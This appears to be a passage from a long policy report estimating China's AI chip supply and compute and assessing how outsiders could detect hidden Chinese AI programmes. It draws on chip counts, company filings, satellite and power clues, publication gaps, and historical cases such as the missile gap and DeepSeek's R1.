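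Analysts also disagree about how many chips Huawei can make. Zakaria's total implies about 350,000 H100-equivalents a year since early 2024. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. That is roughly 140,000 to 360,000 H100-equivalents, so even the top of the forecast implies hardly any growth over Zakaria's yearly rate. The Institute for Progress expects the United States to produce about 6.9 million B300-equivalents in the same year.

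*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) cites an estimate that Huawei's capacity was 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and will be 2.2 percent in 2027. Huawei's output could still grow over that period, because Nvidia's production is growing very fast. Huawei also trails in speed per chip. Figures from Tom's Hardware put its forthcoming Ascend 950DT at 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 35 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200.

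### Chips rented abroad

Rented chips are the largest of Zakaria's four sources and the one he knows least about. His estimate includes clusters that Chinese companies use in Southeast Asia, and he uses a multiplier to account for any he hasn't found. The biggest cluster he includes is a ByteDance project with Oracle in the Malaysian state of Johor. He asked the four main American cloud providers what share of their computing goes to Chinese companies, and none would tell him.

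Zakaria doubts that Chinese developers can use these chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data to and from China. A reader objected that this delay hardly matters for training, which is probably right, because the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the data centre. The reader thought that China's limits on sending user data abroad were the bigger obstacle. Tom's Hardware reports that the new American limits on renting held up Z.ai's next model. If so, at least one Chinese developer was training abroad.

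For years, American law treated renting advanced chips differently from buying them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier official guidance that providing computing capacity fell outside export controls. So a Chinese company that couldn't lawfully buy the best chips could apparently rent them in Malaysia.

An American rule of November 2026 now requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that they know will give companies headquartered in China access to more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", at one data centre or several linked ones. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates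 this to about 750 H100s. At the speed DeepSeek reported, 750 chips would take about five months to train V3 and fifteen months to train V4-Pro. Small Chinese customers can therefore keep renting computing power abroad, but a developer near the frontier would need a licensed supplier.

Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that operators already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Nobody outside the US government can know before mid-February 2027 how much of the rented million will disappear. Losing all of it would cut Zakaria's total by 36 percent, to about 1.8 million. The actual fall will probably be smaller, because some operators may get licences and the rule exempts the recommendation systems of shops and social media companies.

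Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that data centres in the region now have spare capacity. If their owners disclose how much, analysts can roughly estimate how much Chinese tenants used to rent. Malaysia also plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and electricity use.

On the other hand, National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that US officials now say renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. An operator that rented chips to them in 2025 has a good reason not to disclose it.

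### Comparing the totals

Epoch AI estimates that the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents when Zakaria made his count, so China could use about one-seventh of them. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* attributes over 70 percent of the world total to five American companies. It attributes about 5 million to Google alone, which is more than all of China's developers could buy, smuggle and rent combined.

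The size of the American advantage depends on whether the chips that Chinese developers rent count as China's. The five companies' 14 million chips are five times China's 2.8 million if rented chips are included, but nearly eight times the 1.8 million inside China. Adding the chips that other American companies own would bring the second ratio close to the nine to one that Parrack uses in his argument about pacing. Analysts should count rented chips when estimating what Chinese developers can train now, but not when estimating what they could still train after an American crackdown.

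Any such count also goes out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. China's share will fall unless its own supply grows as fast.

### Buildings and electricity

A data centre's electricity supply limits how many chips it can run. Analysts can look for cooling equipment and electrical substations in satellite pictures and use them to estimate a site's power. Estimating the number of chips from that power is harder. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives over 10 gigawatts for 15 million H100-equivalents, or at least 0.7 kilowatts each. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* gives OpenAI 1.9 gigawatts and 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, or 1.1 kilowatts each. At these rates, a 100-megawatt site could run between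 90,000 and 150,000 H100-equivalents. Less efficient Chinese chips would provide less computing power from the same supply.

The million rented chips that Zakaria estimates would need roughly 0.7 to 1.1 gigawatts. In January 2025 Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data centres over a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies (ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*). Malaysia alone therefore had enough power for that many chips, which makes the estimate possible but doesn't confirm it.

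A computing centre can also look more important than it is. Wuhan's AI computing centre claims 400 petaflops. If that figure refers to 16-bit operations, it equals the capacity of about 400 H100s, which would draw about half a megawatt. DeepSeek trained V3 on five times that many chips.

A picture can't show whether a finished hall contains any chips, or who is renting them. Small sites may not show up at all. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that a government could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips, more than StepFun used for its model.

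China's huge electricity supply is not evidence that it has as much computing power. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian notes that industry uses almost two-thirds of it. Cheap power makes inefficient chips more affordable to run, but it can't replace the advanced chips that Chinese developers lack.

### Company accounts

Z.ai, under its old name Zhipu, and its rival MiniMax listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. To list, they had to publish prospectuses with several years of accounts, and they must now report results at least twice a year. Auditors check the annual accounts, and a company that misleads investors risks penalties, so these filings are among the most reliable documents about any Chinese AI company.

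Zhipu reported spending about 2.2 billion yuan on research and development in 2024, seven times its revenue. About 70 percent of that, or roughly $215 million, went on computing. At $2 an hour per chip, that would buy about 107 million chip-hours, enough to run 12,000 H100s all year. This is 38 times the chip-hours DeepSeek reported for training V3, which shows how small a part of a developer's computing the final training run can be.

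The result depends on the price, since Zhipu could have rented twice as many chips at $1 an hour, and local governments sometimes provide computing power cheaply or free. Still, the accounts give a useful upper limit. A single training run of 10²⁶ FLOP at V3's speed would have taken about 85 million chip-hours, or four-fifths of what Zhipu could have bought that year at $2 an hour.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 and 386,000 in 2024, and that it used more than half of its 2024 computing power for research and training. Even using the midpoint of the two figures to allow for growth during the year, OpenAI had about ten times as much computing power for research as Zhipu could have rented.

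MiniMax reported spending about $180 million on research and development in the first nine months of 2025, more than three times its revenue, so it was relying on investors' money to pay for research. Outsiders can watch its cash and fundraising for early signs that it will have to train fewer or smaller models.

Published accounts give little information about the companies that outsiders most want to know about. DeepSeek and Moonshot are private. Alibaba publishes detailed accounts, but its Qwen models account for only a small part of the group's spending. Zhipu and MiniMax may not be typical, since they went public partly because they needed money, while DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund.

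### Staff

Qian reports that at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had about one-twentieth as many employees as Anthropic, and Chinese AI companies paid roughly an eighth of American salaries. If that pay gap holds for DeepSeek, its wage bill was less than one percent of Anthropic's.

Prospectuses give firmer numbers. Zhipu had 883 employees in mid-2025, and MiniMax had 385 a few months later. For private companies, author lists are a rough substitute. The seven DeepSeek papers that the Hoover Institution's researchers examined had 356 different authors. Some of them will have left by now, and the lists may omit people in sales and administration.

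Comparing total staff exaggerates the difference in research staff between American and Chinese developers, because American developers employ many people to sell and support their products. A small staff is also hard to interpret. DeepSeek may need fewer people because it chooses them well, or it may lack the chips to keep more of them busy. Qian favours the second explanation for Chinese companies generally, and says the shortage leaves researchers less free to try new ideas. If she is right, hiring more people wouldn't help much until the companies have more chips.

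### What the inputs can't show

A developer's chips limit how large a model it can train and how many experiments it can run, but they are a much less reliable guide to how good the model will be. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash with about a quarter less compute than V3, yet it reports that the V4-Flash base model beats the base model of V3.2, a later and better version of V3, on most benchmarks. Ranking the models by training compute would therefore have put them in the wrong order. DeepSeek ran those tests itself, and better data may explain as much of the gain as better algorithms.

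Distillation further weakens the link between how many chips a developer has and what it can build. A developer that trains on Claude's answers benefits from the computing power Anthropic used to build Claude, which a count of Chinese chips leaves out. If Chinese developers lose access to American models, they will have to do more of the work on their own chips, and their chip count will become a better guide to what they can build.

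The national total also doesn't show how the chips are divided. China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents are spread over dozens of companies, many data centres and several incompatible kinds of chip, and most of them are busy serving customers or sitting idle. At V3's speed per chip, 100,000 H100s in one place could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks. China has long had enough chips to do this, so the lack of a Chinese model trained on that scale probably reflects how developers share and use their chips as much as how many they have.

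## Looking for work that is not published

A Chinese developer may already have trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP and not released it. Chinese institutions could be withholding finished models or models meant only for domestic users, or running a whole programme in secret.

| Hidden work | How large it could be | What would give it away |
|---|---|---|
| A finished model awaiting release | About one generation ahead of the developer's public model | The launch, later technical reports, trials under invented names, talkative staff |
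| A model kept for domestic or state use | Probably similar to the developer's other models | Purchase notices, users, public models that stop improving |
| A secret programme | Perhaps tens of thousands of chips; many more would be hard to hide | Missing chips, electricity use, construction, hiring, researchers who stop publishing |

The July 2026 talks on model access covered some unreleased models, so such models exist, but there is no good public evidence of a secret programme.

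### Finished models awaiting release

Moonshot's major releases have come about six months apart, so its best internal model is probably rarely much more than six months ahead of its public one. At its recent pace, the frontier gains about seven points on Epoch AI's index in six months.

Developers rarely say when they finished training a model, but outsiders can sometimes use other dates to estimate the minimum or maximum time between then and its release. DeepSeek used an R1 model to help train V3, which it released on 26 December 2024. It released R1 on 20 January 2025, so it had a working version of R1 at least 25 days before that release. (A small preview had been online since November.) For Kimi K3, the maximum may be about five weeks, if the American agencies are right that Moonshot trained it on answers from Anthropic's Fable.

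These are only two cases, and the second depends on a disputed accusation. They suggest waits of weeks, which fits ChinaTalk's impression that Chinese companies rush their models out. American companies can wait much longer. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023.

Chinese developers can't eliminate the delay before a model's public release. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, explains that they must pass a broad security assessment before they offer an AI product to the public. If officials began to take longer over this assessment, Chinese models would come out later but would be no worse.

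The waits matter because most published lags use release dates. Suppose the lag by release date is L months, American developers wait a months before releasing a model and Chinese developers wait c months. The lag between the dates on which they finished their models is then

L + a − c

If a Chinese model is released seven months after a comparable American one, and the American developer waited three months to release its model while the Chinese developer waited one, the true lag is nine months. If the Chinese developer had waited five months, the true lag would be five. Equal waits cancel out, so it is a mistake to shorten the lag to account for China's unreleased models without also accounting for America's.

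China and the United States would be level only if Chinese developers waited seven months longer than American ones to release finished models. Moonshot would then have to finish each major model before releasing the previous one, and a start-up that needs customers has little reason to do that. A difference of a month or two in either direction is quite possible, and outsiders cannot rule it out.

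### Models for domestic or state use

A developer could also finish a model and never offer it to foreigners. Anthropic announced Mythos even though it restricted access to selected American organisations, but a Chinese developer might not announce such a model at all. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* includes one scenario in which Chinese leaders want the strongest models shared with selected domestic bodies, and another in which officials start checking models for hacking ability before release. Both scenarios are invented, so they show only what informed observers find plausible.

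If a company sold such a model to the Chinese public, it would be hard to keep secret, because millions of people could try it and some would post the results. A model used only by ministries would be harder to spot. Remler says the Cyberspace Administration's registry covers public-facing products, so a model for internal government use would presumably not appear in it.

An unpublished model would probably come from a known developer using chips it already had, so there is no reason to expect it to be far ahead of that developer's other work. Remler argues that no Chinese company has the legal grounds or political freedom to refuse the Party. He also notes that practical obstacles slow the military's adoption of civilian technology, so the state can demand a model and still not have a good one in use.

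One possible sign of unpublished work is that a developer keeps hiring and renting chips while its public models stop improving. However, a failed training run looks the same from outside.

### Military and state laboratories

Outsiders can read some military research. Wang Feiyue publishes openly and is one of the ten most prolific authors in CSET's collection. He holds senior posts at both the Institute of Automation and the National University of Defense Technology, which the defence and education ministries run.

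But the collection doesn't show how much AI research the military does. CSET left out many papers on military applications because the technology in them was old, so a low count of military papers would mostly reflect its selection rules. CSET also warned that countries typically don't share strategic research, and it described Beijing as China's main centre for AGI or "at least, its most visible component".

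Purchasing records are another source of evidence. In a 2021 study, CSET researchers found 343 AI contracts among about 66,000 public procurement records from 2020. The military's purchases included autonomous vehicles, software for analysing surveillance images and tools for predicting when equipment would need repair. Little of this looks like AGI, but the records predate modern chatbots and omit secret purchases.

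Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) connects Chinese data centres with the country's military ambitions. Strider sells intelligence about such connections, and SCSP promotes American competitiveness, so both have an interest in finding them. Even a well-documented connection would show only that the military could use a data centre, not what anyone trained there.

*Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* argues that a high-security complex under construction in south-west Beijing could hide a huge data centre. The complex is about ten times the size of the Pentagon and shows signs of underground building, but the article offers no public evidence of a data centre there.

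The size of the site proves very little, because space doesn't limit AI projects. A building for 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres (half an acre), and the complex covers some 1,500 acres. The article identifies one of many places in China where outsiders couldn't rule out a data centre.

### Chips, power and buildings

A secret programme would have to take its chips from a national supply of roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents that companies already want. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP that takes five weeks on 100,000 H100s would take almost a year on 10,000. On a much smaller cluster, training would take so long that the model would be behind the frontier by the time it was finished.

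*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well outsiders could find clusters of different sizes. It draws on work by Epoch AI, which traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Of the rest, 1.1 million were in China with no company identified, and 3.4 million belonged to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. A hidden cluster anywhere in the world could therefore have roughly a million chips at most, and only if one project held them all.

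It is easier to find out who owns a chip than where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, which didn't aim to be complete, covers only about 15 percent of the chips. Epoch also estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled, but no outsider knows which buildings they are in, though most probably went to ordinary companies.

Cooling equipment is the best visible clue, and it becomes less distinctive as a site shrinks:

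- About 10,000 H100-equivalents draw 10 megawatts and usually need cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, which look odd on a small building.
- About 1,000 can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket.
- About 100 fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

An automatic classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test images and missed all four below that size. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends images as an independent check because permits and company announcements are not enough by themselves. Underground sites are harder to identify because images may show digging but not whether it is for computers or a bunker.

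Electricity use is an imperfect clue. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts. A military reactor of the kind used on aircraft carriers could supply that off the grid, and a large steelworks could disguise it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) says that rough measurements of energy use may reveal only large projects. It also suggests checking customs records for key components, which could work better because a data centre needs many components besides AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that suppliers' statements and documents can help too.

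All of these methods are meant to find a hidden building, and a secret project may not need one. The Chinese government could ask Alibaba to run secret training in a known data centre. Satellite images would show the building but not the work inside it. Inspectors with access to the owner's records might notice something strange. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of a large AI company that claims to have spent a billion dollars' worth of computing on weather simulations. Outside observers don't have access to such records. Training spread over many small sites would also be hard to detect, since each site could look ordinary.

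### When researchers stop publishing

The best-known success in detecting secret research from a lack of publications came from Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover spontaneous nuclear fission in 1940. In early 1942, while serving in the air force near Voronezh, he looked through foreign physics journals in the university library. He found that the leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission and that nobody had responded to his own discovery. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin.

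Flyorov was right, and he had good reasons. Fission had been one of the most exciting subjects in physics, and many people at different institutions stopped publishing on it at the same time, while the journals kept printing other physics. He also knew the field well enough to notice which papers were missing.

The story is less encouraging about timing and detail. Soviet spies had obtained British reports on the bomb in the autumn of 1941, so the silence confirmed something the Soviet government had other reasons to suspect. Flyorov could infer from the silence what the Americans thought worth hiding, but not how far they had got towards it. Physicists had begun withholding papers in 1940, two years before the US Army set up the Manhattan Project, and the first reactor did not run until December 1942.

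Researchers often stop publishing on AI, usually because they have changed jobs or subjects. The 32 authors with at least five papers each in CSET's collection would make a reasonable watch list. If one in ten stopped each year for ordinary reasons, about three would disappear annually even with no secret programme. If each stopped independently, the chance of losing ten or more in a year would be less than one in a thousand.

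Researchers' decisions to publish aren't independent, however, because a new policy at one company can silence a whole team overnight. An analyst can look for the cause by checking which institutions and subjects are affected. If everyone at one company stops publishing on every subject, the company has probably changed its policy. If people at several universities and companies stop publishing on one subject but still publish on others, government restrictions are a better explanation. The analyst can then check whether these people are still teaching, supervising students or filing patents.

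A gap in a scientist's publications is also a late sign of unpublished work. Papers often appear months after the work is done, and productive scientists can go a year without publishing for ordinary reasons. By the time a gap is long enough to be convincing, the project may be two years old.

Hiring can give an earlier warning. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends that intelligence agencies first identify the people and organisations likely to do forbidden research, then look for chip rentals and recruitment, and interview researchers and people close to them. Outsiders without secret sources can do only a little of this, mainly by following job advertisements and public research.

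### The lithography machine in Shenzhen

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) shows that a large secret programme can come to light. It reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. These machines print the circuits of the most advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor and could generate EUV light, but it had not made a working chip.

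The government effort behind it had been running for six years and involved thousands of engineers across a network that Huawei coordinated. Former ASML engineers worked under false names and carried false identity cards. Some teams couldn't go home during the working week.

The team finished the prototype in early 2025, but the public didn't learn of it until most of a year later. In April 2025, when the prototype already existed, ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. He may still be right about a machine that factories can use. The government's target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

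Some traces had been public all along. A former ASML specialist's team in Shanghai had filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. In March 2025, an optics institute in Changchun advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers. Huawei recruiters had been approaching ASML's Chinese staff since at least 2020.

An analyst could have concluded from the patents and advertisements that China was working hard on EUV, a goal it hardly denied, but not that a machine was running. Reuters learned that from two people with knowledge of the project, whom it did not name. Huawei and the Chinese government did not respond to Reuters's questions, so the public account still depends mainly on those two people.

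China would probably find an AI programme harder to hide than the lithography project. The lithography team needed skilled people and old machine parts, some of which it could buy second-hand, while an AI project might need a hundred thousand chips, whose makers keep sales records. An AI project is easier to detect by the resources it uses than by the model it produces, since Kimi K3 would fit on one large hard drive.

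The case also can't tell anyone how often such projects stay hidden. Reporters can write only about the ones they discover.

### How likely is detection?

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that outsiders could find most clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody tried to hide them. They can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000, though they think the largest would be hard to conceal. They don't give a probability. Their 10,000 figure rests on a single study using public sources, and they acknowledge intelligence agencies may do better.

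The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks 98.5 percent of existing AI chips could be tracked down, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed some of the writing. The post calculates that a country that hid the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

Those numbers are for a hypothetical scenario in which the United States and China have agreed to regulate AI together. They control the supply of new chips, use manufacturers' customer records to find old ones, and send auditors into each other's data centres. Outsiders in 2026 have none of this help. Even with it, 1.5 percent of the 20.2 million chips that Epoch counted would be about 300,000, enough for a large training run. Only the decade in the estimate is reassuring, and it depends on the assumption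 that progress needs a great deal of computing power.

### A small project with a better idea

The main argument against a hidden Chinese lead is that China lacks the chips for one. American companies have several times as much computing power, and a secret project would get only part of China's. If it used the same methods as everyone else, it would be behind the best American laboratories and probably behind DeepSeek too.

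The usual objection to searching for large data centres is that somebody may find a method that needs far less computing power. CSET expects research on human-like cognition to give China AI with "less computational cost", and a human brain runs on about 20 watts. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect better algorithms to keep reducing the computing power that dangerous abilities require. If that requirement falls far enough, the search will miss the project that matters.

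Outsiders can at least estimate how efficient a hidden project's methods would have to be. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025. A hidden project with 100,000 would need a method 17 times as efficient to match that, or about eight times if OpenAI used half its chips for research. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level with language models was halving about every eight months. At that rate, the hidden project would need to be two to three years ahead in its methods and keep its discoveries from spreading. That is unlikely, though a completely different approach need not follow the trend for language models.

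A shortage of chips also limits how many new ideas a project can test at the scale needed to show that they work. No published brain-inspired system has come close to the best language models on a broad range of tasks.

A hidden lead built on known methods is therefore very unlikely. One built on an unforeseen method is also unlikely, but this is less certain because counting chips can't settle the question.

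The history of nuclear fission suggests where to look for such a method. German chemists discovered fission in 1938 and published their results, and physicists in several countries repeated the work before the field began to keep it secret. A new route to AGI might well start the same way, with a surprising result from a small group in an open journal. An analyst should note who follows up the result, and try to find out why if they all stop publishing.

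## Past misjudgements and what caused them

CSET cites the "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961 as the textbook example of how secrecy can lead to false assumptions. American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have at least 35 times as many long-range missile launchers in mid-1961 as it actually had.

Outsiders have both underestimated and overestimated Chinese AI. Most overlooked DeepSeek until January 2025, and many then overrated it. CSET's 2022 list of institutions to watch left out most of the companies that now build China's strongest models.

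### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. That December, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), American agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs ready for use sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011) traces how the agencies then lowered their figures.

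| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 |
| August 1960 | About 50 (Army and Navy) to 200 (Air Force) |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 (Army and Navy: "a few"; Air Force: at least 120) |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| Later analysis | 4 |

The agencies had good evidence about Soviet missile tests, which they could monitor from abroad, but very little about production or deployment. CIA (1961) contrasted missiles with bombers, for which analysts had solid information on production and military units. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, wrote in February 1961 that the evidence on missile numbers was so poor that "we would prefer to pass over it completely". He felt obliged to give numbers anyway because the threat was so serious.

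Where analysts lacked evidence, they relied partly on Soviet boasts. In February 1959 Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and by June two senior CIA analysts had accepted this as fact. They and their colleagues also assumed that the Soviets would deploy the SS-6, the missile they kept testing. The rocket was reliable, but it was huge and its fuel couldn't stay in the tanks for long. The CIA later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a better model. Because the Soviets kept testing the SS-6 and using it for space launches, the best evidence the analysts had misled them.

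Worst-case reasoning made the overestimate of Soviet missiles larger. When searches found no launch sites outside the test range, the US Air Force argued that the searchers were missing them. In August 1960 it forecast 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963, while the Army and Navy forecast 200. The true number was 91. Bird and Bird point out in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the Air Force stood to gain most from an exaggerated threat. The Army and Navy had no such incentive, yet they forecast more than twice the true number. Worst-case reasoning therefore explains why the Air Force's forecast was so much higher than the others, but not why all the forecasts were too high.

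The first successful spy satellite, in August 1960, photographed more of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights combined. By the summer of 1961, better photographs had shown that many suspected missile sites were something else or were still in the early stages of construction. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, had already reported that the missile gap was a hoax. In September the agencies announced a "sharp downward revision" of their estimate in the CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The United States was in fact ahead by 1961, and probably had been since 1959.

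Two checks could have exposed much of the error in 1960. The first was to work out what a large programme would look like. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, calculated that deploying 500 missiles on the expected schedule would take up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. The second was to look for signs of such a programme. A working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch locations that spring and could confirm only the known test range.

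The second check the agencies could have made was to score their own forecasts. In February 1960 they predicted that the Soviets would have 35 launchers by the middle of that year. By August most of the agencies thought the Soviets had about ten. Since the February forecast had been more than three times too high, they had good reason to lower their forecast for the next three years as well. But the CIA still forecast 400 for mid-1963, exactly the middle of the range it had supported in February.

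Alarming estimates are not always exaggerated. Penkovsky warned that the Soviets would eventually build many missiles, and they did. American estimates in the later 1960s were often too low.

The comparison with AI fails because missiles can be counted. A launcher stays in one place and adds a known amount of military force, so complete photographs of the country could settle the argument. AI capability has no such unit. Analysts can count chips, but the count doesn't measure how good a model is, and a developer can copy a finished model as often as it likes. Analysts would also have less warning, because a company can put a new model on its existing chips within days, while the Soviets needed years to turn a tested missile into a deployed force. AI is easier to assess in one respect, which is that outsiders can download a released model and test it, as American engineers could not do with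 the SS-6.

### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model on 20 January 2025. Within a week the company's app topped the free chart in Apple's American app store. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value, a record for a single day. Many people had assumed that Chinese developers were well behind and that a leading model required as much computing power as American companies used.

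Most of what surprised outsiders was already public. DeepSeek published GRPO, the training method behind R1, eleven months before it released R1. In May 2024 it described the design that let V2 use less memory, and V2's low prices set off a price war in China. It put a preview of its reasoning model online in November. The V3 report, which contained the famous cost figure, came out a month before Nvidia's shares fell. DeepSeek published its technical reports in English, and anyone could download them, so language and secrecy don't explain why so many people missed them.

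Some people had already noticed DeepSeek. In November 2024 ChinaTalk published a translated interview in which its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said his goal was AGI and his problem was getting chips, not money. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, praised DeepSeek's V3 model on the day of its release and remarked on its tiny budget. Dario Amodei wrote in late January 2025 that V3 was the real advance and that Anthropic had noticed it when it came out.

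Other observers probably missed DeepSeek because it had grown out of a hedge fund and had no famous product. Its reports interested specialists, and it released V3 the day after Christmas. R1 was much easier to notice because anyone could use it for free and read its reasoning, while OpenAI charged for its rival model, o1, and showed only summaries of the reasoning.

An analyst could have reduced the surprise by testing V3 in early January and asking what would happen if DeepSeek applied its published reasoning method to it. The analyst couldn't have predicted R1's release date or exact scores, but a strong Chinese reasoning model would have seemed likely. R1 also fitted the existing pattern, though it followed OpenAI's models unusually closely. In DeepSeek's own tests, it roughly matched the full version of o1, then five weeks old, on competition mathematics. OpenAI had released the first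 o1 models just over four months before R1, and Epoch AI has found lags of four to 14 months since 2023.

Commentators then overreacted, taking $5.6 million, the rental cost of the chips for training DeepSeek's V3, as the price of building a company that could compete with OpenAI. That figure also excluded R1's training, which DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in September 2025 had cost $294,000. Some headlines again presented this as the cost of the whole model, although it covered only the extra training that turned V3's base model into R1.

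Amodei competes with DeepSeek and was arguing for export controls, but his comparison was fairer because it was between one training run and another. He said that Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older. By that account, DeepSeek's training run was several times cheaper than Anthropic's, not a hundred times.

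Other people made the opposite mistake and overestimated how many chips DeepSeek had. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, said on television, without giving evidence, that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s that it couldn't talk about because of export controls. DeepSeek hadn't said how many chips it owned, so some people assumed it had only the 2,048 it reported using to train V3, while others assumed it was hiding a huge stock.

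Investors also seem to have concluded that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips. So far they have been wrong, as chip sales have kept growing. Qian thinks many people are still "living in the DeepSeek shock". They accept that Chinese models do worse in tests but suspect that China has some secret advantage the tests don't detect.

### The 2022 watch list

In July 2022 Hannas and colleagues listed ten Chinese organisations for each of three routes to general AI: mainstream computing, brain-inspired research, and brain-computer interfaces or brain-like chips. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation appeared twice, so the list had 29 names. The table shows which of seven leading Chinese developers in 2026 were on it.

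| Developer | Existed in July 2022? | On the list? |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Yes | Yes |
| ByteDance | Yes, since 2012 | No |
| Z.ai (then Zhipu) | Yes, since 2019 | No |
| MiniMax | Yes, but less than a year old | No |
| DeepSeek | No, founded in 2023 | No |
| Moonshot | No, founded in 2023 | No |
| StepFun | No, founded in 2023 | No |

The list named one of the seven companies. Three of the others had not yet been founded, so Hannas and colleagues can't be blamed for leaving them out. The list did include Baidu, Tencent and Huawei, which also build large models, and Hannas and colleagues said it wasn't exhaustive.

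ByteDance is the hardest omission to excuse. Hannas and colleagues call China's big technology companies "BATH", for Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. All four are on the list, but ByteDance, which isn't in the acronym, is missing.

They came closer to finding Zhipu. Their entry for the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) names Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, as one of BAAI's leaders and describes its Wudao 2.0 model as comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3. But they put BAAI under brain-inspired research and didn't trace Tang's link to Zhipu. A month after the list came out, Tsinghua University and Zhipu released an open language model with 130 billion parameters, so an update that autumn could have added Zhipu.

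In 2021, DeepSeek didn't exist yet, but High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, had built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. The cluster had about 30 times the initial capacity of Wuhan's AI computing centre, which Hannas and colleagues regretted having missed. This comparison assumes that the capacity figures for both refer to 16-bit arithmetic. An analyst who found the cluster couldn't have known that High-Flyer would pursue AGI, but would have had good reason to ask why it wanted so many chips.

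The selection criteria help explain these omissions. Hannas and colleagues chose organisations by professional status, accomplishments, published research and declared intentions. Established institutes have had decades to build a reputation, and they have more reason than companies to publish papers and declare their ambitions. A new company has no record, and a hedge fund has little reason to tell competitors its plans. Of the 29 organisations on the list, 21 were parts of universities or state-backed bodies.

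Giving each route ten places made this worse. Mainstream computing received most of the resources but only a third of the places. Another third went to brain-computer interfaces and brain-like chips, where universities did nearly all the work.

In 2023 CSET checked 20 of the organisations against its collection of 850 papers. It found 17 of them, with an average of 25.2 papers each, compared with 3.9 for all Chinese institutions in the collection. CSET took this as support for the original choices. But Hannas and colleagues had chosen the organisations partly for their publications, so a high average was to be expected. The check shows that the organisations were active in the chosen fields, but it doesn't show that they were the most likely to build leading systems.

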